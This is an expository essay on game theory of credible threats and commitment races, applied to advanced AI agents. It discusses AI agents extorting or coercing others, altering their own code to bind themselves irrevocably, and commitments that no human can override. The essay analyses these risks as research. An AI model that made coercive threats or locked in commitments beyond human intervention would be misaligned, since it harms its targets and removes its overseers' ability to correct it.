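# Commitment races and credible threats between advanced AI agents

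## What makes a threat credible

A threat is an announcement that one party will harm another unless it complies, where doing the harm would also hurt the threatener. This gives the target a reason to doubt the threat. If a shop vows to sell below cost until its new neighbour closes, the neighbour knows that the shop would lose money every day it kept its word. So a threatener can gain by binding itself in advance, where the target can see it, to carry out the threat even if it would later prefer not to. When both sides can do this, each wants to do it first, and they may end up bound to a fight that neither wanted. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation a commitment race, a term from Daniel Kokotajlo, and counts it among the dangers of letting AI agents deal with one another.

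The theory of credible threats is much older than advanced AI agents. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out a good part of it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), with wage talks, house sales and the threat of massive retaliation in mind. He started from the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The paradox is easiest to see in a game with two firms and three possible endings.

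### A market with one possible entrant

One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and a second firm, the entrant, decides whether to come in. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 10. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market at normal prices, which gives each firm 4, or fight it with a price war, which gives the entrant −2 and the incumbent 1. The firms are the players of the game, and the numbers are their payoffs, which measure everything each firm cares about. Both firms know all the payoffs.

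A strategy is a plan for what a player will do at every point where it might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. The incumbent's strategy is therefore a plan for how to respond to entry, even if the entrant stays out. The table lists the entrant's payoff first.

| | Incumbent would accommodate | Incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 4, 4 | −2, 1 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

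A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. This game has two, leaving aside strategies that involve chance. In the first, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. The entrant would drop from 4 to 0 by staying out, and the incumbent would drop from 4 to 1 by fighting. In the second, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight entry. The entrant would drop from 0 to -2 by entering, and the incumbent can't gain by changing its plan because it earns 10 whenever the entrant stays out.

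Backward induction rules out that second equilibrium. The method starts from the last decision and works back to the first. If the entrant has come in, the incumbent accommodates, because that gives it 4 rather than 1. The entrant can foresee this, so it enters, which gives it 4 rather than 0. Only entry followed by accommodation survives. Reinhard Selten generalized the test in 1965. He called an equilibrium subgame-perfect if the plans also form an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could be played on its own. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains, a Nash equilibrium only has to be optimal along the path that play actually takes, so it can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out.

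Game theorists of the 1950s could easily miss this. They followed John von Neumann in reducing a game with several moves to a single table like the one above, in which the players pick their plans at the same time. The table leaves out the incumbent's choice after the entrant is already in the market. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling's questions about threats and promises with getting theorists to return to games that keep the order of moves.

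### How much the target has to believe

Real entrants are seldom sure what an incumbent will do. Let *q* be the probability that the entrant assigns to a fight. Entering is then worth

−2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 6*q*

to the entrant, against 0 for staying out. It stays out if *q* is at least 2/3 (at exactly 2/3 it is indifferent, and one can assume that it stays away).

So a threat need not be certain to deter, and an uncertain one can be better for the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent can bind itself to fight with any probability it chooses, using a lottery it cannot rig. Suppose also that some entrants will come in whatever they expect, and that the chance of meeting one is *r*. An incumbent bound to a certain fight expects 10 − 9*r*. One bound to fight with a probability of 2/3 deters the same entrants but averages 2 instead of 1 against a stubborn one, so it expects 10 − 8*r*. With no threat,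 it gets 4. The lottery is therefore worth committing to if *r* is below 3/4, but a certain fight is worth committing to only if *r* is below 2/3. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes the general argument to Schelling, who recommended threats that leave something to chance when one cannot be sure of the adversary's preferences.

### Paying to make the fight worthwhile

Once the entrant has entered, the incumbent does better by accommodating, so its threat to fight is not credible. It can make the threat credible by committing, before the entrant decides, to a penalty *P* if it accommodates. Accommodating then yields 4 − *P* and fighting still yields 1, so fighting is better if *P* is greater than 3. Backward induction now gives the opposite result, because the entrant foresees a fight and stays out. The incumbent earns 10 instead of 4 and never pays the penalty.

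A penalty too small to change the incumbent's choice is worse than no penalty. With a penalty of 2, the incumbent would still get a higher payoff from accommodating (2) than from fighting (1), so the entrant would still come in and the incumbent would lose 2 without deterring it.

Firms do something similar with factories. In models of strategic investment that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces to Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit, a firm builds an expensive plant with low marginal costs, so each additional unit is cheap to make. This may raise the firm's average costs, but it makes high output the firm's best choice. Competitors can see this and act more cautiously, and the firm can gain more from their caution than it wasted on the plant.

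The timing of the penalty matters as much as its size. The penalty has to be in place, and the entrant has to know about it, before the entrant moves. Schelling advised anyone who expects a threat to act before the threat is made, because the other side then has neither an incentive nor a commitment to retaliate. If an entrant has already signed its leases and cannot withdraw, the incumbent can no longer deter it, and an incumbent that binds itself then only guarantees the price war. The same happens if the two firms act at the same time, or if the entrant learns of the penalty too late.

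### Threats, warnings, promises and bluffs

Suppose fighting gave the incumbent a payoff of 5 instead of 1. "Enter and we will cut prices" would then be a warning, because the incumbent would want to cut prices after entry anyway. Schelling regarded such statements as merely communicating one's own incentives. With the original payoffs, the same statement is a threat, because the incumbent would prefer not to carry it out. The incumbent is bluffing if it makes the threat without having bound itself and plans to accommodate the entrant if it enters anyway.

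A promise commits the speaker to something the other party wants, at a point where the speaker would be tempted not to deliver. It differs from a threat partly in who can release the speaker. The recipient of a promise can waive it, but a threat fails if its target can do the same, because the target always would. Promises can be just as hard to make convincing. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to free his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear to keep quiet, but there is no way to make the oath binding. Many threats also contain a promise not to harm the target if it complies, and a target that expects to be harmed either way has no reason to give in.

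A threat can deter even if the threatener would not carry it out. In the entry game, deterrence depends on the entrant's estimate, *q*, and the expression 4 − 6*q* does not include what the incumbent will in fact do. An entrant that wrongly puts *q* at 0.8 stays out, and nobody discovers the bluff. If the incumbent faces a real penalty but the entrant does not believe in it, the entrant enters and a price war follows.

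The claim becomes true when the target predicts the threatener accurately. For an entrant that makes no mistakes, *q* is 1 if the incumbent would fight and 0 if it would not, so a bluff is worthless. The less accurate the prediction, the less the claim holds. Suppose half of all incumbents have bound themselves, all of them claim to have done so, and the entrant has a test that is right nine times in ten. If the test indicates a real commitment, the entrant puts the chance of a fight at 0.9 and stays out; otherwise it puts the chance at 0.1 and enters. A bluffer passes the test one time in ten and has an expected payoff of 4.6, slightly more than the 4 it would get by openly accommodating. A bound incumbent's expected payoff is 9.1. Better prediction removes the bluffer's gain and makes being bound more valuable.

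"Credible" has two meanings here. Hammond and colleagues call a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through, which a good liar could achieve. Under Selten's test, a threat is credible if following through would be the actor's best move when the time came. A target who is a poor judge may believe a threat that fails Selten's test or doubt one that passes it.

### Ways to bind oneself

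Schelling observed that it is easier to convince people of something true than of something false, and concluded that a bargainer who wants others to believe he won't budge should make it true. The crudest way is to remove the option of backing down. If a general destroys the bridge behind his own troops, the enemy can see that he cannot retreat.

A party can also make a threat credible by delegating the decision to someone with fixed instructions or different incentives. After an accident, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a motorist who is settling out of court, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Reputation can also make a party's threats credible without delegation if later opponents are watching, as when a chain store faces one competitor after another.

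When an action is carried out automatically, nobody can be persuaded to change it. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which makes threatening the clerk pointless because the clerk cannot open the door. In this example, the potential victim, rather than the threatener, benefits from giving up a choice.

Contracts are the most flexible commitment device but also the easiest to escape. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to buy it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he will refuse it, and a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise the house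 will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

The incumbent's penalty has the same weakness if it is payable to someone. Once the entrant is in, a fight leaves the holder of the penalty with nothing and the incumbent 3 worse off than accommodating without the penalty. Any payment between 0 and 3 for cancelling the penalty therefore benefits both, and an entrant that foresees this deal will enter. Schelling's remedy was to bet with so many people that gathering them all to renegotiate would be impractical. Burning bridges avoids the problem because nobody holds a claim that the incumbent could pay to cancel. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "soft" devices, which change what an agent gains from its options, from "hard" ones, which remove options.

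### Alone or together, with or without conditions

Dafoe and colleagues call a commitment unilateral if one party can make it alone, as when a general burns a bridge, and multilateral if several parties must agree before it takes effect, as with a legal contract. Unilateral commitments are easier to make, but two parties can make commitments that are incompatible. Schelling described a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, with each letter binding once signed. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible positions and there is no sale. Similarly, two drivers heading toward each other on a narrow road can both commit to not swerving, and then they crash.

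Commitments also differ in whether they depend on what others do. A large firm that adopts a technical standard whatever other firms do has made an unconditional commitment. Deterrence requires a conditional commitment, because if the incumbent bound itself to price-war terms whether or not anyone entered, it would keep the entrant out but lose the profits it wanted to protect.

Cooperation can also depend on conditional commitments. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with payoffs that Myerson uses. Two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. Both get 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets 50 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by being aggressive, whatever the other does. If one player commits unconditionally to being friendly, the other still does best by being aggressive and getting 50. But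 if the first player commits to being friendly if and only if the other is, the other gets 30 by being friendly and only 20 by being aggressive, so it does better to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues use this to argue that conditional commitments are more powerful than unconditional ones, though they add that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct. Enough of them together can serve the same purpose as a treaty. For example, under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits to giving its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same commitment.

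When both players make conditional commitments, those commitments may not determine an outcome. Bastianello and Ismail (2021) show this in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, where they treat a conditional strategy as a function from the other player's action to one's own. If one person will go on holiday exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no pair of actions satisfies both conditions. If each will go exactly when the other does, two pairs do, because they can both go or both stay. In their basic model, Bastianello and Ismail give both players the worst payoff in the game whenever there isn't exactly one pair of actions that satisfies both conditions. That rule is a modelling choice, but agents need some rule for these cases, because without one they do not know what they have committed to.

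### Why software might bind itself more firmly

In 1956 Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Their methods were ambiguous, uncertain or only occasionally available. People change their minds, and nobody can directly check how firm a negotiator's resolve is.

Software removes some of these obstacles. A program can carry out an instruction without reconsidering it, and its owner can let others inspect it or run it beforehand. There is a separate theory of programs that read each other. Dafoe and colleagues point to cryptographic protocols, tamper-resistant hardware and "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. People can delegate commitments that depend on complicated states of the world to these tools, without a central authority to enforce them. Hammond and colleagues add that an AI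 system could commit to erasing what it has learned in confidence, which humans cannot do because they cannot forget at will.

An agent's commitment is credible only as far as others can verify the program behind it. An owner may show one program and run another, or replace the program overnight, and then the agent's promise is no more credible than the owner's. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for ways of monitoring which agents people deploy. They acknowledged in early 2025 that mutual transparency between programs had no practical applications yet.

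Binding commitments can serve good or bad ends, so Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use." The ability that lets two wary agents escape a prisoner's dilemma also lets one of them profit from extortion. In their ransomware example, victims hesitate to pay because the hacker may keep the files locked anyway, so a hacker who could bind himself to restore the data on payment would collect more often. Hammond and colleagues also expect coercion with AI-controlled weapons to become more frequent if actors can attach credible threats to complicated demands.

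A firm commitment is dangerous even when its purpose is defensive. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system made retaliation more believable by leaving little chance to call it off, but a launch triggered by a false alarm would have been just as hard to stop. Hammond and colleagues would like to keep humans in the loop for such decisions, but they concede that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand them to machines.

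Dafoe and colleagues wonder whether multilateral devices such as contracts might favour cooperation over coercion. This seems partly right, since nobody would agree to be threatened. But contracts can also aid coercion, as in the ransomware case, where once the files are locked, the victim would gladly sign a contract that required the attacker to return them on payment.

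## A chain store that fights its competitors

An incumbent that faces a single entrant has no reason to fight once the entrant has come in. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974; published in a journal in 1978) used a small game to examine whether a firm with shops in many towns could scare off later competitors by fighting the first one at a loss. He found that it could not if everyone is perfectly rational, but he did not expect real people to behave as the theory recommends.

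### Twenty towns

A chain store has a branch in each of twenty towns, and each town has one possible entrant. The entrants decide one after another whether to come in. If one does, the store either accommodates it or fights it with a price war. Everyone sees all earlier decisions, and the store wants the largest total across the towns. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, gives Selten's payoffs for each town:

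| What happens in the town | Entrant | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Entrant enters, store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

A fight costs the store 2, and the store earns 3 more when an entrant stays out than when it accommodates one. A fight would therefore be profitable if it kept even one later entrant away. The store earns 100 if all twenty stay out and 40 if it accommodates all twenty.

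Backward induction starts in the twentieth town. The store has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates and gets 2 instead of 0. The last entrant foresees this and enters, whatever happened earlier. In the nineteenth town, fighting would be worthwhile only if it kept the last entrant out, which it can't do. So the store accommodates there too, and the nineteenth entrant enters. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, all twenty enter and the store never fights.

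This holds even for an entrant that has watched the store fight fifteen times in a row. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the entrant's predictions do not change, although it has seen behaviour it was certain it would never see.

Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". He thought it more plausible that the store would fight early entrants, keep most of the others out and accommodate only near the end. In an example from Trockel's *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986), the store fights the first seven entrants and the next nine then stay out. By that point it has already earned 45, more than the 40 it would get by accommodating every entrant.

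Selten's explanation was that human rationality is limited. He proposed that people make decisions at three levels, so someone can understand the induction and still not act on it. If that were the whole explanation, AI agents that reason more consistently than people might be worse at deterrence. But two papers from 1982 explain deterrence without assuming that anyone reasons badly.

### A small chance that the store likes fighting

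Selten's entrants know exactly what the store gains and loses. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) made them slightly unsure. In their model, the store is probably ordinary but has a small chance of being tough, meaning it would rather fight an entrant than accommodate it. Only the store knows which it is. The payoffs in each town are as follows, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1.

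| What happens in the town | Entrant | Ordinary store | Tough store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Entrant enters, store accommodates | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, store fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Selten's game fits this table with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5 once we subtract 2 from the store's payoffs and 1 from the entrant's, then halve them all. An entrant will enter only if the probability of a fight is at most *b*, because its expected payoff from entering is *b* minus that probability.

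A tough store always fights, so a store that accommodates even once reveals that it is ordinary. Selten's induction then applies, and every later entrant comes in. When many towns are left, an ordinary store would lose far more from those entries than from a fight, so it fights as a tough store would. The entrants can work this out, so they stay away.

Let *n* be the number of towns left, counting the current one, and let *p* be the probability that the current entrant assigns to a tough store. Kreps and Wilson show that the entrant stays out if *p* is greater than *b*ⁿ and enters if *p* is less than *b*ⁿ. For *b* = 0.5 the thresholds are:

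| Towns left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out if *p* is above | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

If entrants start with a 1% suspicion that the store is tough, they stay out while seven or more towns remain, so in Selten's game the first fourteen stay out and the fifteenth comes in. Kreps and Wilson note that even a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to keep them out while more than ten towns remain.

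The powers of *b* come from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is *b* or less. A tough store always fights, so if the chance of a fight was at most 50%, seeing one at least doubles the probability that the store is tough. Starting from 1%, six such fights would raise that probability to at least 64%, and then nobody would risk entering. An ordinary store with many towns ahead of it would therefore need to fight only a few times before the remaining entrants gave up.

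Near the end, an ordinary store fights only some of the time. With six towns left and a 1% suspicion that the store is tough, an ordinary store fights with a probability of about 31%. Including the chance that the store is tough, the entrant faces a 32% risk of a fight. In Selten's units, entering is worth 1.36 on average, against 1 for staying out. With seven towns left, the risk would have been 64% and entering would have been worth only 0.72. If the store does fight with six towns left, the next entrant's suspicion rises to 1/32, the threshold at which entering and staying out are equally good for it. That entrant stays out with a probability of 1/*a*, or two thirds. By fighting, the store gives up 2 for a two-thirds chance of gaining 3, so fighting and accommodating are equally good for it.

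An ordinary store, which does not like fighting, expects a total of 82 over the twenty towns: 5 from each of the first fourteen and an average of 2 from each of the last six. If the entrants knew it was ordinary, it would get 40. The 1% suspicion therefore raises its expected total by 42, and it never has to fight in the first fourteen towns.

There are other equilibria, including some in which a fight makes entrants think the store is less likely to be tough. Kreps and Wilson exclude these as implausible, which leaves the pattern of play they describe as the only one, apart from ties.

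### How much depends on the kind of doubt

Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same result without a store that enjoys fighting. Their store always loses money by fighting, but entrants think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of either fighting or accommodating every entrant. This gives them a reason to predict its behaviour from its past. As the chance that it follows either rule approaches zero, so does the chance that it actually fights, but the chance that the prospect of a fight keeps entrants out does not.

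Milgrom and Roberts also mention real price wars. Government studies in the early twentieth century found that shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. Procter & Gamble met fierce price wars when it brought Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, and it did not expand into New York City. Milgrom and Roberts admit that, at least for the shipping lines, it is hard to tell whether the price cuts were meant to deter later entrants.

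The store can benefit even when every entrant knows that it is ordinary. An entrant that is unsure whether the others know this may stay out, because it expects the store to fight in order to deter them. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that each entrant must also know that the others know, and so on. Selten's result needs the store's payoffs to be common knowledge in this sense, which is a strong assumption about a real market.

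That makes the result fragile, but it also makes the predictions of the 1982 models easy to change. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could produce almost any behaviour in a long game by choosing the right small doubt, and they added that game theory doesn't help with the choice. In their model, the store deters entrants because the entrants suspect it is tough. If they suspected some other oddity, the outcome could be different.

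Rosenthal would rather have each entrant directly estimate how likely a fight is, without asking what the store's payoffs might be. If the last entrant is not quite sure that the store will accommodate it, entering is less attractive. The store then loses a little less by fighting in the previous town, so the entrant there should think a fight more likely, and the doubt can grow with each earlier town. But Rosenthal doesn't say where the estimates should come from.

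Trockel keeps all the payoffs known but changes the order of moves, so the store chooses its response in each town before it knows whether anyone will enter. Deterrence is then an equilibrium that passes the stricter tests. This seems close to assuming the answer, since the store's problem in Selten's game is that it decides after the entrant has come in.

### When both sides have a reputation to protect

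The entrants so far have had no reputation of their own. Kreps and Wilson show that their basic model gives the same result if one entrant returns to all the towns instead of a new one appearing in each. The result changes greatly if the store is also unsure whether that entrant is tough, meaning that it gains by entering even when the store fights. An ordinary entrant then has a reason to keep entering, so that the store will think it is tough and stop fighting.

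The result is a war of attrition. In each round, an ordinary player on either side gives in with a small probability and otherwise keeps fighting, and every round they fight makes both sides look tougher. Whoever gives in first loses the remaining towns. Once the fight has settled into this pattern, an ordinary player expects to do no better by fighting on than by giving in immediately.

One side can be more likely than the other to give in at the start. Kreps and Wilson solve a version in which the store and the entrant can act at any moment. With Selten's payoffs, and with each side seeing a 1% chance that the other isn't ordinary, their formulas imply that an ordinary entrant gives in at once about four times in five. This is because winning is worth more to the store, relative to the cost of fighting, than to the entrant. In the remaining cases the two fight, even though both are almost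 certainly ordinary.

Both sides have reason to pretend to be tough only if both have a stake in later rounds. An entrant that comes only once has little reason to do so. Two AI agents that expect to deal with each other for years are in more danger, because each can gain from looking stubborn.

### What an AI agent would need

Reputation makes a threat credible only if the threatener has enough future dealings to make a fight that harms it worthwhile. Those it deals with later must be able to see what it did, and they must believe they are facing the same agent or one that will act the same way. Chain stores usually meet these conditions, but whether AI agents do depends on how people deploy them.

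The number of future dealings matters even if each one is small. In the last town, the entrant stays out only if it puts the chance of a tough store above 50%, so a 1% suspicion doesn't deter entry in a single encounter. The agent must also care enough about later dealings. According to Kreps and Wilson, an ordinary store accommodates the first entrant if it values the next town at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the current one, which is 40% with Selten's payoffs. By the same figure, an agent that cares only about its own later payoffs has no reason to fight for its reputation if the chance that its operator replaces it after each dealing is above 60%. An agent that cares about its operator's profits, or about goals that its successor will share, has more to gain from fighting.

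Copies of an agent can make its reputation more valuable. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, and a thousand copies with a shared record can use it far more often than a single agent. But a concession by any copy then exposes them all, at least if others believe that the copies are alike. The copies also have to meet entrants one after another for the reputation to work. If twenty copies meet twenty entrants at the same moment, no entrant can learn from what happened to another, so each copy is like a store in its last town and the 1% suspicion doesn't deter any of the entrants.

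A reputation can outlast whoever earned it. The 2016 study notes *Kreps (1990)* credit David Kreps's book chapter *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* with separating the identity that holds a reputation from the entity behind it. A firm can keep its good name while its staff changes. An AI developer's reputation for standing firm could likewise carry over from one model to the next, provided others expect the new model to behave like the old one.

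Retraining weakens that expectation. If an operator may have changed how its agent responds to pressure, the agent's past fights are poor evidence of what it will do next. Operators may also be able to abandon a name with a damaged reputation and start again under a new one. An agent would then lose less by conceding, so it would have less reason to fight. Kreps and Wilson say that reputation is powerful in their model partly because it is so easily destroyed.

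An ordinary store can imitate a tough one only because entrants can't tell them apart. If an AI agent's program is public and everyone knows that everyone has read it, an ordinary agent can't pass for a tough one, and Selten's induction applies again. To deter challengers, the agent would have to change its program so that it really would fight.

Reputation can also fail to make a threat credible when the stakes are very high, even if the agent has a long future. In Selten's first town, keeping out all nineteen later entrants is worth at most 57 to the store, so an ordinary store would accommodate the first entrant if fighting it cost more than that. An encounter that could destroy one of the agents is an extreme case, because the loser would have no later dealings in which to use its reputation.

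### Will reputation restrain AI systems?

Reputation can protect the target of a threat as well as the threatener. A child who refuses to hand over lunch money may get hurt today but face fewer demands later. In Selten's game, the child is the store and the bullies are the entrants. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, uses this example to explain why agents that care only about consequences don't give in to every credible threat. He thinks that in most ordinary situations the stakes are low enough that concern about future bullying outweighs the harm of refusing now.

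He worries that this will not hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. One reason is that an agent may give in to a devastating threat even if doing so invites more threats later. Another is that an AGI may not believe it lives among other powerful agents that would bully it if it showed weakness, in which case it has little to gain from looking strong. He adds that some AGI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than people are, so they would have less to fear from making threats.

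Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so they might be rare among AGIs too. He replies that they do happen, especially where no authority keeps order, and that people should want AGI to do better than humans in this respect. He also thinks the comparison understates the danger, because people can't bind themselves for life at will, while an AGI might do so by altering its code. He makes these points tentatively, in an informal essay without a model, and says he is not certain the problem is a big one.

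The 1982 models give some reason to think that reputation will matter more than Kokotajlo expects. In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, it can matter even if an agent faces a single opponent rather than many powerful rivals, as long as they meet repeatedly and the opponent has a very small doubt about the agent's motives. AI agents that trade or negotiate repeatedly under a lasting name could easily meet those conditions. The models are less reassuring about the encounters that worry Kokotajlo most, in which one threat could decide the whole outcome.

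It is also unclear whether stronger reputation effects would make AI agents less coercive. Reputation helps whichever side has more future dealings and can show others what it did. A company that many extortionists approach gains by becoming known for never paying. An extortionist with many victims gains by becoming known for carrying out its threats, and a victim that expects to meet it only once has no similar reason to resist. If reputation effects were weak among AI agents, some threats would weaken, and so would some of the resistance to them.

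Kokotajlo's point about altering code therefore seems more important than his doubts about reputation. In the chain-store models, a threatener without a reputation can't make an ordinary threat credible in a single encounter. An agent that can rewrite itself, and prove that it has done so before the other side chooses, can make its threat credible without a track record or any future dealings.

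## Two drivers who can each commit first

An agent that can bind itself by rewriting its own code may face another that can do the same. Game theorists study this situation with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who sees the other throw their steering wheel out of the window has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

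### Chicken without commitments

The payoffs below come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Driver A's payoff comes first.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither driver randomizes. In one, A dares and B swerves. A's payoff would drop from 5 to 3 if A swerved, and B's would drop from 1 to −9 if B dared. The other equilibrium is the same with the roles reversed.

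In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver dares. Daring is then worth

−9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 14*p*,

and swerving is worth

*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

Daring and swerving have the same expected payoff when *p* is 1/6. If each driver dares with that probability, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Each driver's expected payoff is then 8/3, or about 2.67, and they crash one time in 36 (about 2.8%).

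The two payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except a crash, where they add up to −18. So whenever the drivers are in the same position, each has an expected payoff of 3 minus 12 times the probability of a crash, and anything that makes a crash more likely hurts them both.

They could avoid the risk by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain why they might not agree to this even if they could make the agreement binding. If each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects 5 and has no reason to accept a coin toss. A driver who expects less also has a reason to hide it, because claiming to be sure of winning strengthens their bargaining position.

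### Adding a chance to commit

Now suppose that before the drivers choose, each can either commit irrevocably to daring or wait. They decide at the same time, and then each finds out what the other did. If both have committed, they crash. If only one has, the other swerves, because 1 is better than −9. If both have waited, they play ordinary Chicken, and for now we assume they play the random equilibrium, which is worth 2.67 to each.

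| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 5 | 2.67, 2.67 |

This is another game of Chicken, with a payoff of 8/3 (about 2.67) in place of 3. Let *c* be the probability that the other driver commits. The expected payoff is 5 − 14*c* from committing and *c* + (8/3)(1 − *c*) from waiting. These are equal when *c* is 7/37, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver commits about 19% of the time.

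Each driver's expected payoff falls to 87/37, or about 2.35. The probability of a crash rises to 5.4%, of which 3.6 percentage points come from both drivers committing and 1.8 from both waiting and then both daring.

The drivers commit more often than they chose to dare in the original game because waiting is less attractive than swerving was. If both swerve, they get 3 each, but if both wait, they still have to play a risky game. Each driver will therefore accept a higher risk of a clash before deciding not to commit.

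Each driver would still want the ability to commit. The next table compares what they can expect if both, one or neither of them has it.

| | B can commit | B cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| A can commit | 2.35, 2.35 | 5, 1 |
| A cannot commit | 1, 5 | 2.67, 2.67 |

If B can't commit, A gets 5 with the ability to commit and 2.67 without it. If B can commit, A gets 2.35 with the ability and 1 without it. So A is better off with the ability in both cases, and so is B, but both get more if neither has it (2.67) than if both do (2.35). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so agents might keep improving their ability to bind themselves even if they all understood the danger.

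More chances to commit make things worse. Suppose the drivers have several chances in a row, see after each one whether the other has committed, and play the symmetric equilibrium throughout.

| Chances to commit | Expected payoff for each driver | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 2.35 | 5.4% |
| 2 | 2.07 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 1.47 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 15.9% |

As the number of chances to commit grows, the expected payoff falls towards 1, which is what a driver gets by giving in to a committed opponent. The probability of a crash rises towards 1/6. The drivers also become more likely to commit at the first chance, with the probability rising from 19% if they have one chance to 28% if they have ten.

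### When one side simply wins

The commitment stage also has two asymmetric equilibria. In one, A commits and B waits, so A gets 5 and B gets 1. In the other, B commits and A waits. In either case there is no risk of a crash, and the ability to commit doesn't reduce the drivers' total payoff, which is still 6.

The same thing happens if one driver can commit before the other can. Commitments are therefore most dangerous when nobody knows who is first. A convention could settle this, such as giving priority to the car going uphill, as long as both drivers know the convention and agree on which one is going uphill.

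Even a driver whom the convention favours may have to commit. Suppose everyone expects A to dare and B to swerve if both wait. If A trusted this convention and always waited, B would commit, because committing would give B 5 and waiting only 1. To deter B, A has to commit with a probability of at least 2/7.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In these calculations, the drivers know the payoffs and can commit at a definite stage. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo extends the idea to AGIs that may alter their own code long before they meet. His argument depends on a narrow sense of "consequentialist", meaning an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and gives no weight to how its options came about, even if someone maliciously set it up to face a bad choice. He excludes the looser sense in which anyone who values obeying a moral law is also a consequentialist,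 though he admits that his definition is fuzzy.

He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have created. A consequentialist driver who sees the other's steering wheel fly out of the window compares a payoff of 1 for swerving with −9 for going straight, and swerves. It is irrelevant to such an agent that the other driver threw the wheel out to make it swerve, because that is already in the past.

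So an agent of this kind can gain a great deal by committing before another one does. It can demand concessions by threatening harm, unless its victim has already committed to refusing. If the two have to divide something, or could settle on any of several equilibria, the one that commits first can get much more. Kokotajlo thinks this can be true even if they deal with each other repeatedly. He cites the folk theorem, which shows that a repeated game can have a very wide range of equilibria, each sustained by the threat of punishing anyone who departs from it. An agent that commits early enough may be able to choose which equilibrium the others have to accept.

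"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other, not to clock time. At any point, an agent yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday, before news of A's commitment arrives. Neither driver knew of the other's commitment when making their own, so they crash just as if they had acted at the same moment. Now suppose A will not commit until Friday, but B studies A's program on Monday and predicts that A will commit. B then takes that commitment into account when choosing, so a consequentialist B swerves even though A hasn't done anything yet.

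Thinking about the other agent is therefore risky. B would have been in a stronger position had it committed to daring before reading A's program, provided that A would learn of this before committing. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that is better at predicting others may discover their commitments before making its own and yield to them, so it can lose to a simple program that always dares.

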